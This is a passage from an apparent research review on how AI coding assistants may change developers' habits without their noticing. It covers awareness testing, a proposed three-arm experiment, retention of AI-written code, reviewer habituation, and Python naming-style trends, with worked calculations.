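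An open question, such as whether the assistant introduced any new practices, doesn't hint at the answer, but it misses much of what people noticed. They may think a detail is too small to mention, or assume that the researcher wants a general rule and leave out the fragments they remember. When Yakura and colleagues asked an open question in the synonym experiment, only 15 of the 496 people reported the chatbot's word choices. Like the four of 20 in the CodeA11y interviews, that figure is a lower limit on awareness. A "yes" can also mislead. In *Implicit Learning of True and False Belief Sequences*, 11 of 18 participants said they had noticed something particular, but their accuracy in recognising the actual sequences was 49%, where guessing would give 50%.

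A recall question directs the developer to a particular topic without giving the answer. The researcher might ask the developer to list everything the assistant put in the form, or to sketch its code on paper. The developer then doesn't have to guess what is worth mentioning, but may still have forgotten some of it. Shanks and St. John cite a memory experiment in which participants recognised items they had failed to recall, but recalled none they had failed to recognise.

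In a recognition test, the developer sees several pieces of code and says which ones the assistant produced. Some must be *foils*, which the developer has never seen, because people readily claim to remember things that did not happen. In a study by Zindulka and colleagues, participants claimed to have worked on about a quarter of the foils, and on 39% of the foils for a problem they really had worked on. If only one version of the newsletter form has a label, a developer who knows that forms should have labels can pick it without remembering it. The foils should therefore contain other sensible additions, such as a note that the field is compulsory, and people who never saw the label should take the same test to show how often guessing succeeds.

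The test must also be long enough. *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* (Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks, 2015) reviewed 73 studies in which people learned the layout of repeated visual displays, supposedly without knowing it. Nearly four-fifths of the awareness tests gave no statistically significant result, and researchers had taken this as proof that people were unaware. However, the pooled results showed a modest but clear degree of awareness. In one experiment, recognition did not differ significantly from chance over 24 trials but did over 96. A single question about a single label would be a very weak test, so a coding study should include several unrequested practices and several examples of each.

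Participants can also think aloud as they work, which records what they notice before they forget it. But this method can create the awareness it is meant to measure. In an experiment by Baeyens and colleagues that Shanks and St. John describe, people later recognised 18% of the pairings they had seen, but 77% if the researchers had asked about the pairings during learning. Asking participants to say whatever comes to mind is safer than asking them to report anything new. Even so, people seldom remark on what they accept without thinking, and their silence doesn't prove that they missed it.

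Leading questions cause the same problem in an interview. "Did you notice that the assistant labelled the fields for blind visitors?" encourages developers to say yes out of politeness. It may also prompt them to look at the code and understand the label for the first time, so that they become aware of it only because of the question. Researchers must therefore ask specific questions last, after every task in which a developer could act on the hint.

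Shanks and St. John set a strict standard for calling learning unconscious because they wanted to know whether unconscious learning exists. They accept that people often learn things they cannot put into words, and think this matters in practice. A developer who recognises the label only when someone points to it was perhaps aware of it in Shanks and St. John's sense, but is unlikely to mention it in a code review or repair it when it breaks. Spontaneous reports and recognition are useful for different practical questions, so researchers should publish both.

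### Hiding the purpose

People who know that a study is about accessibility will look for labels, so researchers have to conceal something. Mowar and colleagues disguised their assistant and left accessibility out of the recruitment criteria. In a milder deception, Li and colleagues told participants that a bonus depended on the quality of their code, then paid it to everyone. Ethics boards approved both studies.

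Concealment means that participants consent to something they don't fully understand. A consent form can say that the researchers will explain some aims only at the end, in a *debriefing*. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), which tested whether a writing assistant could shift people's opinions, reports that 1,469 participants completed such a debriefing, in a median time of 109 seconds. The researchers considered the harm minimal, partly because the change in opinion was probably temporary. A study of habits cannot be defended that way, because its purpose is to find a lasting change. It should be limited to practices that developers would probably welcome once they understood them, and labels are a good choice.

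A debriefing can also provide data. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose between keeping a book they had selected and taking cash, then chose again after learning which products were sponsored. Developers could likewise revise their forms after the debriefing, and those who removed the label would have adopted something they did not want.

### A model experiment

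To measure use, habit and awareness separately, a study could compare three versions of one assistant. The *plain* version returns forms without labels. The *silent* version adds labels without mentioning them. The *disclosed* version returns the same code as the silent one, plus a sentence saying that it added a label so that screen readers can name the field. Current models often add things unasked, so the researchers would have to check that the plain version leaves labels out.

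1. Every developer builds a short form unaided. Those who already label its fields leave the main comparison, since they have no habit to gain.
2. Chance assigns the rest to one of the three versions, and they build several forms with it while the editor logs who typed what.
3. After a break, they build a different form in an empty project with no AI.
4. About four weeks later, they build another one, again without AI.
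5. The researchers then ask an open question, a recall question and a set of recognition questions with foils, in that order, and finish with the debriefing.

The silent and plain groups differ only in the labels, so a difference between them in step 4 is carry-over. The silent and disclosed groups differ only in the explanation, so a difference between them is the effect of disclosure. Participants will probably use other assistants during the four weeks, but random assignment should spread that influence evenly across the groups.

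The weak point is that by step 5, developers may have forgotten labels they noticed earlier. Asking them sooner would spoil the task in step 4, so researchers could recruit extra people for each group, question them straight after step 3 and leave them out of step 4.

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose 20% of the silent group mention the label before anyone names it, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 50% with disclosure. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm in a two-sided test and want *80% power*, meaning an 80% chance of finding the rise if it is real. The average of the two proportions is 0.35, and the number needed in each group is:

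n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5)]² / (0.5 − 0.2)² = 38.4

That requires 39 people per group, or 117 in all. If a fifth don't return after four weeks, the study must start with 49 per group. With only 20 per group, it would miss the rise about half the time. Detecting a smaller rise, from 20% to 35%, would take 138 per group.

The silent group's results can be interpreted only by comparison with the plain group's, because some developers will start labelling fields for other reasons. In the table, "more" means more than in the plain group, and "awareness" means performance on the recognition test.

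| Labels in work with the assistant | Labels in unaided work four weeks later | Awareness | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | No more | No more | The assistant supplied the labels. Developers kept them without noticing and formed no habit. |
| More | No more | More | Developers noticed the labels but left them to the assistant, or did not think them worth typing. |
| More | More | No more | A silent change of habit, provided the recognition test was long enough to detect awareness. |
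| More | More | More | Developers learned the practice and know it. They may have noticed it at once, or only when they found themselves typing labels. |
| No more | No more | More | Developers saw the labels and removed them. |
| No more | More | Either | Developers removed the labels at first and took up the practice later. This would be surprising enough to need a repeat study. |
| No more | No more | No more | The labels had no effect, or the study was too small to find one. |

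## Do developers keep or undo what the assistant adds?

Most studies of what happens to AI-written code track whole suggestions or count lines without regard to what the lines do. They seldom examine one part of a suggestion, such as a label in a form, separately from the rest. Their figures therefore measure how developers treat AI code in general, and only occasionally how they treat a particular practice.

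Agents add a lot of code for developers to keep or undo. On a standard set of real programming problems, Goel and colleagues found that the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer who originally solved the problem. Most of the extra lines were tests. Outside test files, the ratio was only 1.09. On average, about 11% of the code in an agent's change was unneeded.

### The first few minutes

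Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*, analysed logs from a completion tool for Ansible, a language for automating computer administration. They followed 3,910 people who returned to the tool after their first day. These users accepted 40,938 suggestions, about two-thirds of those they received. They left 60.60% of the accepted suggestions unchanged, edited 13.85% lightly, rewrote at least half the text in 6.62%, and deleted 18.16% entirely.

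The data come from 2023 and 2024, from a small model that wrote about six lines at a time, so they are a poor guide to the rates for current tools. Sahoo and colleagues also could not tell why users deleted suggestions. One explanation they offer is that the editor showed suggestions in grey text that was hard to review, so some users may have accepted suggestions to read them before deciding whether to keep them.

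The same logs contain a rare measurement of how users treat a single practice they didn't request. Each step in an Ansible program names a module, the component that carries out the step. Ansible's style checker recommends the full name, such as `ansible.builtin.debug`, but many people write just `debug`. The tool always wrote the full name. Users shortened it in 346 cases, or about 1% of the suggestions they didn't delete, often leaving the rest of the step unchanged. Those users preferred the short form, but the many who kept the full name may have liked it or may not have cared, because the program runs the same either way.

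*How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,141 developers who used a completion tool in their own projects. The developers abandoned 31% of completions within 15 minutes, and the amount of editing dropped steeply after that. Most completions were either kept nearly whole or removed. Of the edits, 56% changed what the code did, 14% improved its quality, and 10% adjusted details such as variable names. If developers usually keep or discard a completion whole, then whether they keep a form label depends largely on whether the rest of the form was good.

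*Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (Davalos and Zhang, 2026) reanalysed data from short laboratory tasks and found far lower retention. Participants kept 13.7% of accepted completions intact to the end of the task and discarded 62.2%. They discarded 81.1% of the passages they had copied from a chat and kept none whole. In a separate set of writing tasks, people kept 93% of the characters the AI supplied.

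Davalos and Zhang suggest that people scrutinise code more than prose because code has to run, and they go back to it when it fails. They caution that the two sets of tasks also differed in their participants, the length of the suggestions and the detail of the logs. If they are right about scrutiny, developers would treat a form label more like prose than code, because the form runs with or without it.

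### Comments, expertise and time

Li and colleagues tested whether programmers adopt more of the code they are given when it contains comments. Each of the 173 participants had up to ten minutes to solve one of five JavaScript puzzles alone, then up to ten more to revise their answer with the help of a correct solution from ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see that solution with or without comments.

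The researchers combined their four measures of similarity to the AI's code into one adoption score. Comments raised this score by 0.336 (p = 0.027), or about a third of a standard deviation if the score was scaled in the usual way. The measures ignored comments, so people must have taken more of the code.

Li and colleagues think that comments made the code easier to understand, and that experts may also read them as a sign of quality. They tested neither explanation, but the second is consistent with an experiment they cite by Börstler and Paech, in which even poor comments made code seem more readable. A comment above an unnecessary block of code could therefore make developers less likely to remove it.

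The study detected no effect of expertise on adoption, and no evidence that the effect of comments depended on expertise. But it was too small to show that beginners and experts respond alike. The published p-value of 0.922 for that comparison implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.3 for each standard deviation of expertise, and both ends of that interval are nearly as large as the effect of comments. Expertise was also self-reported, and half of the participants had programmed for three years or less.

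Only seven people left their code unchanged after seeing the AI's solution. Li and colleagues conclude that the solution influenced the other 96%. That goes too far, because some may have used the extra time to finish what they had already started.

Javahar and colleagues studied smaller, line-by-line decisions. They recorded the screens of ten students using Amazon's CodeWhisperer, then logged the keystrokes of ten others, nine of them graduate students. The students worked through three pairs of Python tasks of increasing difficulty. When the log indicated that text came from the AI, the researchers counted it as a completion if the student had already typed part of the line, and as a fully suggested line if not. They then searched the submitted files for the inserted lines.

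They describe four patterns of use:

- **Refining in small steps.** Students accepted the end of a line, then trimmed it, often one letter at a time.
- **Instructing through comments.** They wrote comments such as "get the date from the file name" to prompt the tool, and some of these never reached the final file.
- **Borrowing a structure.** They accepted text they didn't want because it had a useful shape. One student accepted "Write a program that prints your favorite color", deleted more than half of it and typed the real request on the end.
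- **Combining sources.** They left the editor to consult other material and pasted in what they found.

The student who borrowed the sentence about colours accepted all of it and kept part of it, but never wanted such a program. Anyone judging the tool by a log of acceptances would count that as a success.

Students retained more of the AI's text in the later tasks:

| | Basic Python | Working with files | Operating system tasks |
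|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested code lines retained | 39% | 58% | 65% |
| Suggested comment lines retained | 38% | 58% | 88% |

Javahar and colleagues suggest that students came to trust the tool, or that harder tasks made them accept more. The study can't separate the two, because difficulty rose along with experience. Retention of comments would also rise, even if trust stayed the same, if students used fewer throwaway comments as instructions in the later tasks. Giving half of the students the hard tasks first would have helped separate trust from difficulty, but the study would still have been too short, at a few hours, to show a lasting change.

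### From the agent's draft to the finished project

A coding agent's work must be in a *commit*, a saved set of changes in a project's history, before anyone else can build on it. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 agent sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Of the code the agents wrote, 59.4% reached a commit. Developers left out 29.8%, and agents or developers overwrote the rest.

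Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote practically all the committed code, compared with 55.9% where both contributed. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher figure may reflect better output or less scrutiny. An automated security scanner found 0.47 new problems per 1,000 lines in the agent-written commits and 0.15 in the shared ones, which is some reason to suspect less scrutiny, or at least not to equate retention with quality. Still, developers in the agent-written sessions objected to the agent's work after nearly half of their prompts, about as often as developers who wrote some of the code themselves.

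Once merged, code written by agents lasts about as long as other code. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines in 215 public repositories for at least five months. By the end of 2025, later changes had altered or removed 28.0% of the lines in agents' pull requests and 34.5% of those in people's, with each pull request weighted equally. The gap was not statistically significant when each line was weighted equally, which let a few enormous pull requests dominate. There was no gap in the first two weeks.

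Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, likewise found no significant overall difference between agent and human code in 182 repositories, after allowing for how long each line had been in place. The reasons for change did differ, with bug fixes altering 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human lines within 180 days. Rahman and colleagues saw no clear difference in the reasons, though they studied an earlier period and counted commits instead of lines. In both studies, some of the "human" code probably came from assistants that left no trace.

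In Rahman and colleagues' data, lines in test files, whoever wrote them, changed at about a 27% lower rate than other lines. In Xia and Miller's data, style or formatting commits were only about half as likely to alter agents' lines as lines written by humans. The tests and formatting that agents commonly add therefore seem likely to stay. They may stay because they suit the project, but people also have little reason to open a test that passes.

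Faults can last as well. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran automated checkers on code before and after 302,579 AI-written commits, then looked for each new fault in the latest version of the project and found that 22.7% were still there. Among faults more than nine months old the share was 22.8%, so time alone did little to clear them. A manual check of 99 faults showed that the method had correctly judged whether the fault survived in about 85% of cases. The researchers did not compare these faults with those in human-written code, so the figures do not show that AI's faults last unusually long.

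Their examples suggest that faults disappear when something draws attention to them. A maintainer removed an unused variable the next day, in a commit that mentions an error from the project's automated style checker. In another project, a function referred to a variable that did not exist. That fault lasted 42 days, although it would crash the program whenever anyone used the function. A web request with no time limit, which could leave a program waiting forever, had been in place since December 2024. A missing or broken label draws as little attention as the missing time limit.

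### What a surviving line proves

Code can stay because the developer read and approved it, because nobody read it, or because somebody noticed it and thought it harmless. *How Novices Use LLM-Based Code Generators to Solve CS1 Coding Tasks* (Kazemitabaar, Hou and colleagues, 2023) gives direct evidence that beginners keep code without checking it. In 13% of cases, learners submitted AI code as their final answer without running it. Of 166 examined cases in which the AI supplied more than the learner needed, learners dealt with the surplus correctly in 62%, kept a surplus part that was wrong in 30%, and deleted a useful part in 7%.

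Deletion is just as ambiguous. A developer may consider the label and reject it, or lose it while repairing something else, as may have happened to some of the accessibility features that participants removed while adjusting the look of a page in the CodeA11y study. A sufficiently detailed log can separate some of these cases:

| What happened to the label | What a log may show | What remains uncertain |
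|---|---|---|
| The developer read and approved it | An edit to its wording, or a later repair | Approval usually leaves no trace |
| Nobody read it | The developer committed a large change without opening the file | A file may be open and still go unread |
| The developer noticed it and thought it harmless | Nothing | It looks the same as approval |
| The developer rejected it | A deletion of the label alone, or a stated reason | Whether the developer knew what it was for |
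| The developer removed it by accident | The label vanished along with a larger block | The developer may have wanted it gone too |

Selective deletion is the clearest of these signals. The Ansible users who shortened a module's name and left the rest of the step alone had evidently looked at the name. A commit message that explains the deletion can be even clearer, though few deletions come with one. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a developer removed a risky setting that Copilot had introduced and described the change as a security improvement.

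Editing an addition is often better evidence that a developer noticed it than leaving it untouched. A developer who changes the label "Email address" to "Your work email" has read it and decided to keep a label there. A strict count of surviving lines would leave out this label because its text changed.

The log must also record whether a developer or an agent made each change. Xia and Miller found that agents made nearly half of the later changes that altered or removed agents' lines. If one agent adds a label to a form and another later rewrites the form without it, the developer may never have known about the label.

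## Have developers' habits changed in everyday work?

Since coding agents arrived, pull requests on public projects have had much longer descriptions and somewhat more tests, and Python function names have moved towards a style that language models tend to use. But agents can write descriptions, tests and names, so developers' own habits may have changed little.

### Longer descriptions and a few more tests

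Awan looked for signs of *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop checking things carefully when working alongside reliable automation. The study followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agent activity began, and compared them with 228 developers in repositories without agent activity. It used eleven measures of coding effort, testing and code review.

The only large effect was on pull request descriptions, which explain a change to reviewers. They became 76.8% longer (r = 0.561, where researchers usually call anything above 0.5 large). All three measures of testing also rose, but by less. Coding effort held steady, although editor logs in *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues, 2026) showed that AI users wrote and deleted substantially more code. Awan concludes that developers who work with agents document and test more, and put in no less effort.

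The longer pull request descriptions are weak evidence of a new habit among developers, because an assistant may have written them. Agents that open pull requests also write the descriptions, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research by Watanabe and colleagues showing that different agents write them in systematically different ways. Developers who open pull requests themselves can still ask an assistant to summarise the change.

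A minority of such summaries could produce the whole increase. Suppose an assistant's description is three times as long as the developer's own. If assistants wrote 38.4% of the descriptions and people wrote the rest as before, the average length would rise by 0.384 × (3 − 1) = 0.768, or 76.8%. If the assistant's descriptions were four times as long, 25.6% would be enough. Both multiples are assumptions, but they are plausible given how long agents' descriptions of their own work can be.

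Developers may also have had good reasons to write more themselves. Colleagues need more explanation of code that an agent wrote. Developers who have learned to give agents detailed instructions may also start to explain things more fully to people, which would be a welcome change of habit.

Tests raise the same question of authorship, and counting them also doesn't show how well they check the code. A useful test runs part of a program and compares the result with the expected one, a comparison programmers call an *assertion*. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) studied 86,156 changes to test files in agents' pull requests. They warn that a test file without explicit assertions runs the code but does not verify its behaviour, so a check that only looks for test files overestimates how well a change has been tested.

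A developer can even give up a testing habit while producing more tests. In *test-driven development*, a programmer writes a small test first, then just enough code to pass it, and repeats. In *Practices I Abandoned with Agents*, Tornhill (2026) describes giving this up after 25 years because forcing an agent through steps designed for human thinking cancels many of the agent's advantages. An agent could fill such a developer's pull requests with tests, and anyone counting them would think the developer had become more diligent about testing. This change was not silent, since Tornhill had taught the method and wrote an article about abandoning it.

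The 669 developers in Awan's study also amount to fewer than 669 independent cases, because developers in the same repository share templates, rules and reviewers. One new template could lengthen everybody's descriptions at once. The study uses the *AIDev* dataset, which ends in August 2025, when most coding agents were only months old. Habits that take a year to form would probably not show up in it.

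### Are reviewers getting careless?

Awan found that reviews had become quicker, less detailed and more permissive. The same change appeared in the control repositories, and Awan attributes it to wider trends in software development.

AI may have contributed to those trends, since developers in the control repositories could still use code completion or chat tools. Awan's result therefore counts against the idea that agents in a developer's own project made reviews laxer, but it is less informative about whether AI in general did.

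Agents now also do much of the reviewing. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared pull requests by agents and people in the same repositories. Of the human-written pull requests that received a review, 52.93% had reviews only from agents, 25.21% only from people, and 21.86% from both. A short human review is not necessarily careless, since an agent may have already listed the faults.

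The kind of comments people write has also changed. On pull requests written by agents, 25.92% of human review comments were instructions to an agent, compared with 1.63% on those written by people. An instruction such as "Add a label to this field" is shorter than an explanation of why the field needs one, and reviewers have less reason to explain themselves to an agent. The average comment could therefore become less detailed even if reviewers are just as attentive as before.

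*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that reviewers themselves have changed. It tracked 400 people across 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they left 22% fewer comments on individual lines. The rise followed each reviewer's experience rather than the calendar date, which makes it harder to attribute to better models. Approval of human-written pull requests fell in the same repositories over the same period.

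This does not necessarily contradict Awan, since a reviewer who became more lenient with agents and stricter with colleagues might show little change overall. The rise also does not have to mean that reviewers became careless. They may have learned which jobs an agent does well and how to describe them, so that more of its pull requests deserved approval. The median size of the pull requests did not change, but size is only a rough measure of difficulty. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

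Code review is a better place to look for changed habits than descriptions or tests, because a person still decides whether to approve the code, even when an agent has drafted the comments.

Pull requests on public projects are at least as likely as before to receive some kind of review. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of human-written pull requests without a review stayed near 14% from about May 2025, while the share for agents' pull requests fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026. Agents do much of the reviewing, however, so more reviews don't necessarily mean that people are giving the code more attention.

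### Underscores in Python

Names are a good place to look for small changes that nobody decided on. Programmers have to name every function, but the choice of name doesn't affect how well the program runs. A function that checks an email address could be `validate_email`, `validateEmail` or `ve`. The first style, lower-case words joined by underscores, is called *snake_case*, and the second *camelCase*. Python's official style guide recommends snake_case for functions.

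For *code_transformed*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 22,074 repositories linked to arXiv preprints, dating from early 2020 to the third quarter of 2025. They sorted the names in more than a million files by format. To keep large projects from dominating the results, they averaged across the files in each repository and then across repositories. In Python, the average share of function names in snake_case rose from 40.7% in the first quarter of 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025.

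The researchers identified the coding style of language models by comparing several models' solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, with solutions people had submitted before 2020. The models used more snake_case and longer function names, and most avoided variable names that were a single letter or ended in a digit. Names in the Python repositories changed in the same ways. For example, models use the variable name `max_length` more often than people do, and it also became more common in the repositories.

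The resemblance is suggestive, but contest entrants write under time pressure and have little reason to choose descriptive names. Comparing models with them probably exaggerates how much the models differ from people working on ordinary projects.

Xu and colleagues say that some of the trends began before language models, which they think probably accelerated them. The 40.7% starting point was measured only a few months after ChatGPT's release, so the rise of 9.1 points includes any increase that would have happened without the models. Style checkers and automatic formatting had long been pushing Python programmers towards common conventions.

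C and C++ show fewer clear trends. Snake_case became more common there too, but the average variable name got shorter, even though every model tested tended to use longer ones. The proportion of comments showed no clear trend in Python or in C and C++. If models were changing all developers' habits, the evidence should be more consistent.

The researchers also report that code on GitHub scored better on maintainability after early 2023 and had fewer estimated bugs. Both measures come from formulas based on the number and variety of symbols in the code. The bug estimate is a calculated "effort" score raised to the power of two-thirds and divided by 3,000, not a count of actual bugs.

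Longer names can also raise the snake_case figure, even if no one's preferred style changes. The researchers classed a one-word name such as `validate` as lower case, and `validate_email` as snake_case. A programmer who switches from the first to the second may only be adding a word, not choosing snake_case over `validateEmail`. One-word function names became less common in the Python repositories, so at least part of the rise may come from more descriptive names.

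The repositories in each quarter also came from different people. According to the published counts, computer science papers supplied 73% of the Python repositories in the first quarter of 2023 and 83% in the third quarter of 2025. This shift cannot fully explain the rise in snake_case, which occurred both within computer science and outside it. But newcomers who had learned Python more recently could have raised the average even if no established programmer changed habits.

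Xu and colleagues conclude that models may be pushing human developers towards the conventions models prefer. But they did not measure how much of the code on GitHub came from models, so they cannot tell which names human developers chose and which models chose.

### Naming in six languages

Tamura and Tsugawa (2026), in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, studied a much broader set of public repositories, created between 2015 and September 2025 and written in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Java, Go or Rust. They took nine measurements, such as average length and the share of names in snake_case, for each of three kinds of name (functions, their inputs and variables), which gave 27 features per repository.

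The first comparison divided repositories created in September 2025 by whether any commit message from the first weeks mentioned ChatGPT, Claude, Codex, Copilot or DeepSeek. Those with a mention had longer names in all six languages. In Python, their function names averaged 15.99 characters, compared with 13.69 in the other repositories, and 80.2% were in snake_case, compared with 73.2%. In Java, where camelCase is the norm, 85.6% of their function names were in camelCase, compared with 77.8%. The repositories with AI mentions therefore followed the usual convention of each language more closely.

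The researchers then asked whether newer repositories had become more alike. They scaled all 27 features from 0 to 1, used them to calculate the distance between pairs of repositories, and averaged the distances for repositories created in the same quarter. For Python, the average fell 19.7%, from 1.389 in the first quarter of 2023 to 1.115 in the third quarter of 2025. Repositories in the other languages also became less varied in their latest quarters, but TypeScript repositories had been growing more varied for years before that, and JavaScript repositories had already gone through one decline in variety and a recovery.

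A lower average distance means that repositories resemble each other more, but it does not show that they are all approaching the style a model would choose. The researchers also examined each repository as it stood when they downloaded it, so a project created in 2019 could contain code from 2025. This problem is limited because roughly 70% of the repositories created before 2025 received their latest commit within a month of being created.

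Tamura and Tsugawa also built a network of almost nine million GitHub users, linking two users if both had contributed code to the same repository. In every language except Rust, repositories with closely linked owners had more similar names than those with distant owners. This remained true among the newest repositories, even as the overall variety of names shrank.

An assistant can also preserve a local style, so this does not prove that human habits have not changed under the models' influence. When Xu and colleagues gave models a correct human solution to revise, the results stayed fairly close to it. In Python, similarity to the human code ranged from 0.50 to 0.85, where 1 is the maximum, compared with 0.21 to 0.27 when the models worked from the problem description alone. An agent that imitates the surrounding code would keep a team's names similar even if nobody on the team still typed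 them. Close collaborators may also share code, or may have chosen to work together because they already had similar tastes.

The weakest part of Tamura and Tsugawa's study is its detection of AI use. A commit message may mention ChatGPT because the project is a chatbot, and most people who use an assistant have no reason to say so. The search found a mention in only 4.0% of the Python repositories created in September 2025, and in 0.8% of the Java ones. *Agentic Much?* (2026), which used the traces that agents leave, estimated that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted a coding agent. The two samples differ, but Tamura and Tsugawa's comparison group almost certainly contains plenty of AI-written code. If so, the real difference between names written with and without AI is probably larger than the one they measured. They describe the groups as "detected" and "not detected" rather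 than as users and non-users.

### Could the models account for the whole rise?

A short calculation shows how little the Python figures reveal about people. Suppose that people's naming habits have not changed at all since early 2023, and that they still use snake_case for 40.7% of function names. Models now write a share *a* of the functions, and use snake_case for a share *m* of them. The overall share of snake_case is then:

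overall share = a × m + (1 − a) × 40.7%

Setting the overall share to the observed 49.8% and solving for *a* gives:

a = (49.8 − 40.7) / (m − 40.7)

If models use snake_case in 70% of function names, they could produce the entire rise by writing 31% of the functions (a = 9.1 / 29.3), even if no person changed how they name functions. If models use it in 90%, they would need to write about 18% (a = 9.1 / 49.3).

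The 70% and 90% are assumptions. Tamura and Tsugawa's 80.2% for repositories with AI mentions can't replace them, because it mixes names written by people with names generated by models. They also pooled all the names in a repository instead of averaging file by file. Even their repositories without AI mentions reached 73.2%, far above the 49.8% in Xu and colleagues' data.

*Who is using AI to code?* (2025) provides independent evidence of how much code models write. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish AI-written Python functions from human ones. The human examples included functions from 2018, before capable code-writing models existed, and a model generated similar functions for the AI examples. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) reports the resulting estimate that AI wrote roughly 29% to 30% of American contributors' Python functions by the end of 2024. These contributors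 differ from the academics in Xu and colleagues' sample, and the classifier makes mistakes, but the estimate is close to the 31% that the calculation requires. The share was probably higher by the third quarter of 2025.

The formula can also be used in reverse to work out what people must have been doing, given the models' share and preferences. The table shows the percentage of function names that people would have written in snake_case by the third quarter of 2025. A figure above 40.7% means they moved towards snake_case, and a lower one means they moved away from it.

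| Functions written by models | Models use snake_case for 60% | For 70% | For 80% | For 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 48% | 46% | 45% |
| 20% | 47% | 45% | 42% | 40% |
| 30% | 45% | 41% | 37% | 33% |
| 40% | 43% | 36% | 30% | 23% |

The same observed rise is thus compatible with people adopting the models' style, ignoring it or moving away from it. If the programmers who already liked snake_case were the keenest to delegate their work to an assistant, the names that people still typed could contain less of it without anyone changing their habits.

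The calculation treats all code from early 2023 as human-written, although some programmers already had assistants by then. It also attributes the whole rise to the models. If older trends would have brought the figure to 43.7% anyway, models that use snake_case 70% of the time would need to have written only 23% of the functions.

Repository data of this kind can show that the code has changed, and sometimes that the change coincides with AI use. It could show that developers themselves had changed only if the rise were too large for the models to have produced, and the models could have produced all 9.1 points. Evidence about habits would have to come from functions that people wrote without AI.

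People may still pick up a model's naming style indirectly, because programmers learn conventions from the code they read. A newcomer to Python now reads more underscores and longer names than one did in 2022. Someone who has never used an assistant could pick up the style this way, and would have even less reason to know where it came from.

### What engineers say has become normal

Engineers do report new habits, but these are broader than naming. Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional software engineers who used AI assistants in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, with surveys in October 2024 and April 2025. The first survey had 158 eligible participants, the second had 101, and 95 people took part in both. Participants lived in 28 countries, but 41% of the first group were in New Zealand.

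By the second survey, 82% said they spent less time writing code when using an assistant, and 2% said they spent more. Most of this change had happened before the study began, since 81% of those who answered both times had already reported in October that they spent less time. None of the six activities in the survey changed significantly over the following six months.

The balance between activities changed. Vella and Blincoe grouped designing, writing and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) as creation, and reviewing, testing and debugging as verification. Participants rated each activity from 1 (much less time with an assistant) to 5 (much more). The average for verification exceeded that for creation by 0.26 points in October and by 0.53 in April (p = 0.006). The April verification average was 2.92, just below the "about the same" mark of 3, so the engineers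 reported spending slightly less time on verification, with a larger drop in creation.

The written answers about looking things up contained the clearest account of a settled habit. In the first survey, an engineer described what they did when they had a coding problem: "I now go to ChatGPT first, even before any search engine." Six months later, people described the same behaviour, but often as normal rather than new. Over the same period, 82% had changed their combination of tools, and the average number of tools per person had risen from 1.9 to 2.9. People seem to have kept the habit of asking an AI first even as the products they used changed.

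These are habits of using an assistant, and the engineers knew they had them. The survey recorded perceptions rather than behaviour, and its questions covered broad activities such as testing and debugging. No question would have prompted engineers to mention that their function names had grown longer or that they had begun to label form fields, and they might not have noticed such changes.

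## Do developers notice how their work has changed?

Sergeyuk and colleagues, most of whom work at JetBrains, a maker of code editors, used a survey to record what developers believe about their work and a code editor's logs to record what they do. They describe the result as a "silent restructuring" of software work. JetBrains' *Understanding AI’s Impact on Developer Workflows* (2026), the company's summary of the study, goes further and calls the changes in behaviour "largely invisible to the developers themselves".

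### Two years of editor logs

The logs came from 800 devices, and the study treats each device as one developer. The logs run from October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared, to October 2024. Half of the devices belonged to "AI users", who used the company's JetBrains AI Assistant at least once every month from April to October 2024. The other half belonged to "non-users", who never used it during those two years.

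The researchers made monthly counts of five kinds of event as rough indicators of productivity, code quality, editing, reuse of outside code and switching between tasks. They fitted a straight line to each group's counts over 24 months, with a separate starting level for each device.

For the survey, JetBrains invited 1,231 developers who had earlier said they used AI tools. Sixty-seven completed it, and 62 of them had used AI for coding. They rated how their work had changed since they began using AI, on a scale from "significantly decreased" to "significantly increased".

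| Event in the logs | AI users, monthly trend | Non-users, monthly trend | Survey topic | Increased | No change | Decreased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 | Productivity | 82.3% | 14.5% | 3.2% |
| Debugging sessions started | No clear trend | −0.46 | Code quality | 48.4% | 41.9% | 9.7% |
| Deletions | +102 | +7.6 | Editing one's own code | 43.5% | 50.0% | 6.5% |
| Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 | Use of outside code | 37.1% | 43.5% | 19.4% |
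| Returns to the editor from other windows | +6.4 | −7.6 | Context switching | 25.8% | 53.2% | 21.0% |

Each trend is the average month-to-month growth in the monthly count, so by the end of the 24 months the average AI user was making about 2,350 more deletions a month than at the start (102 × 23). The claim of a silent restructuring is based on the contrast between these trends and the survey, in which half of respondents reported no change in how often they edited their code and slightly more than half reported no change in context switching.

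### Do the answers contradict the logs?

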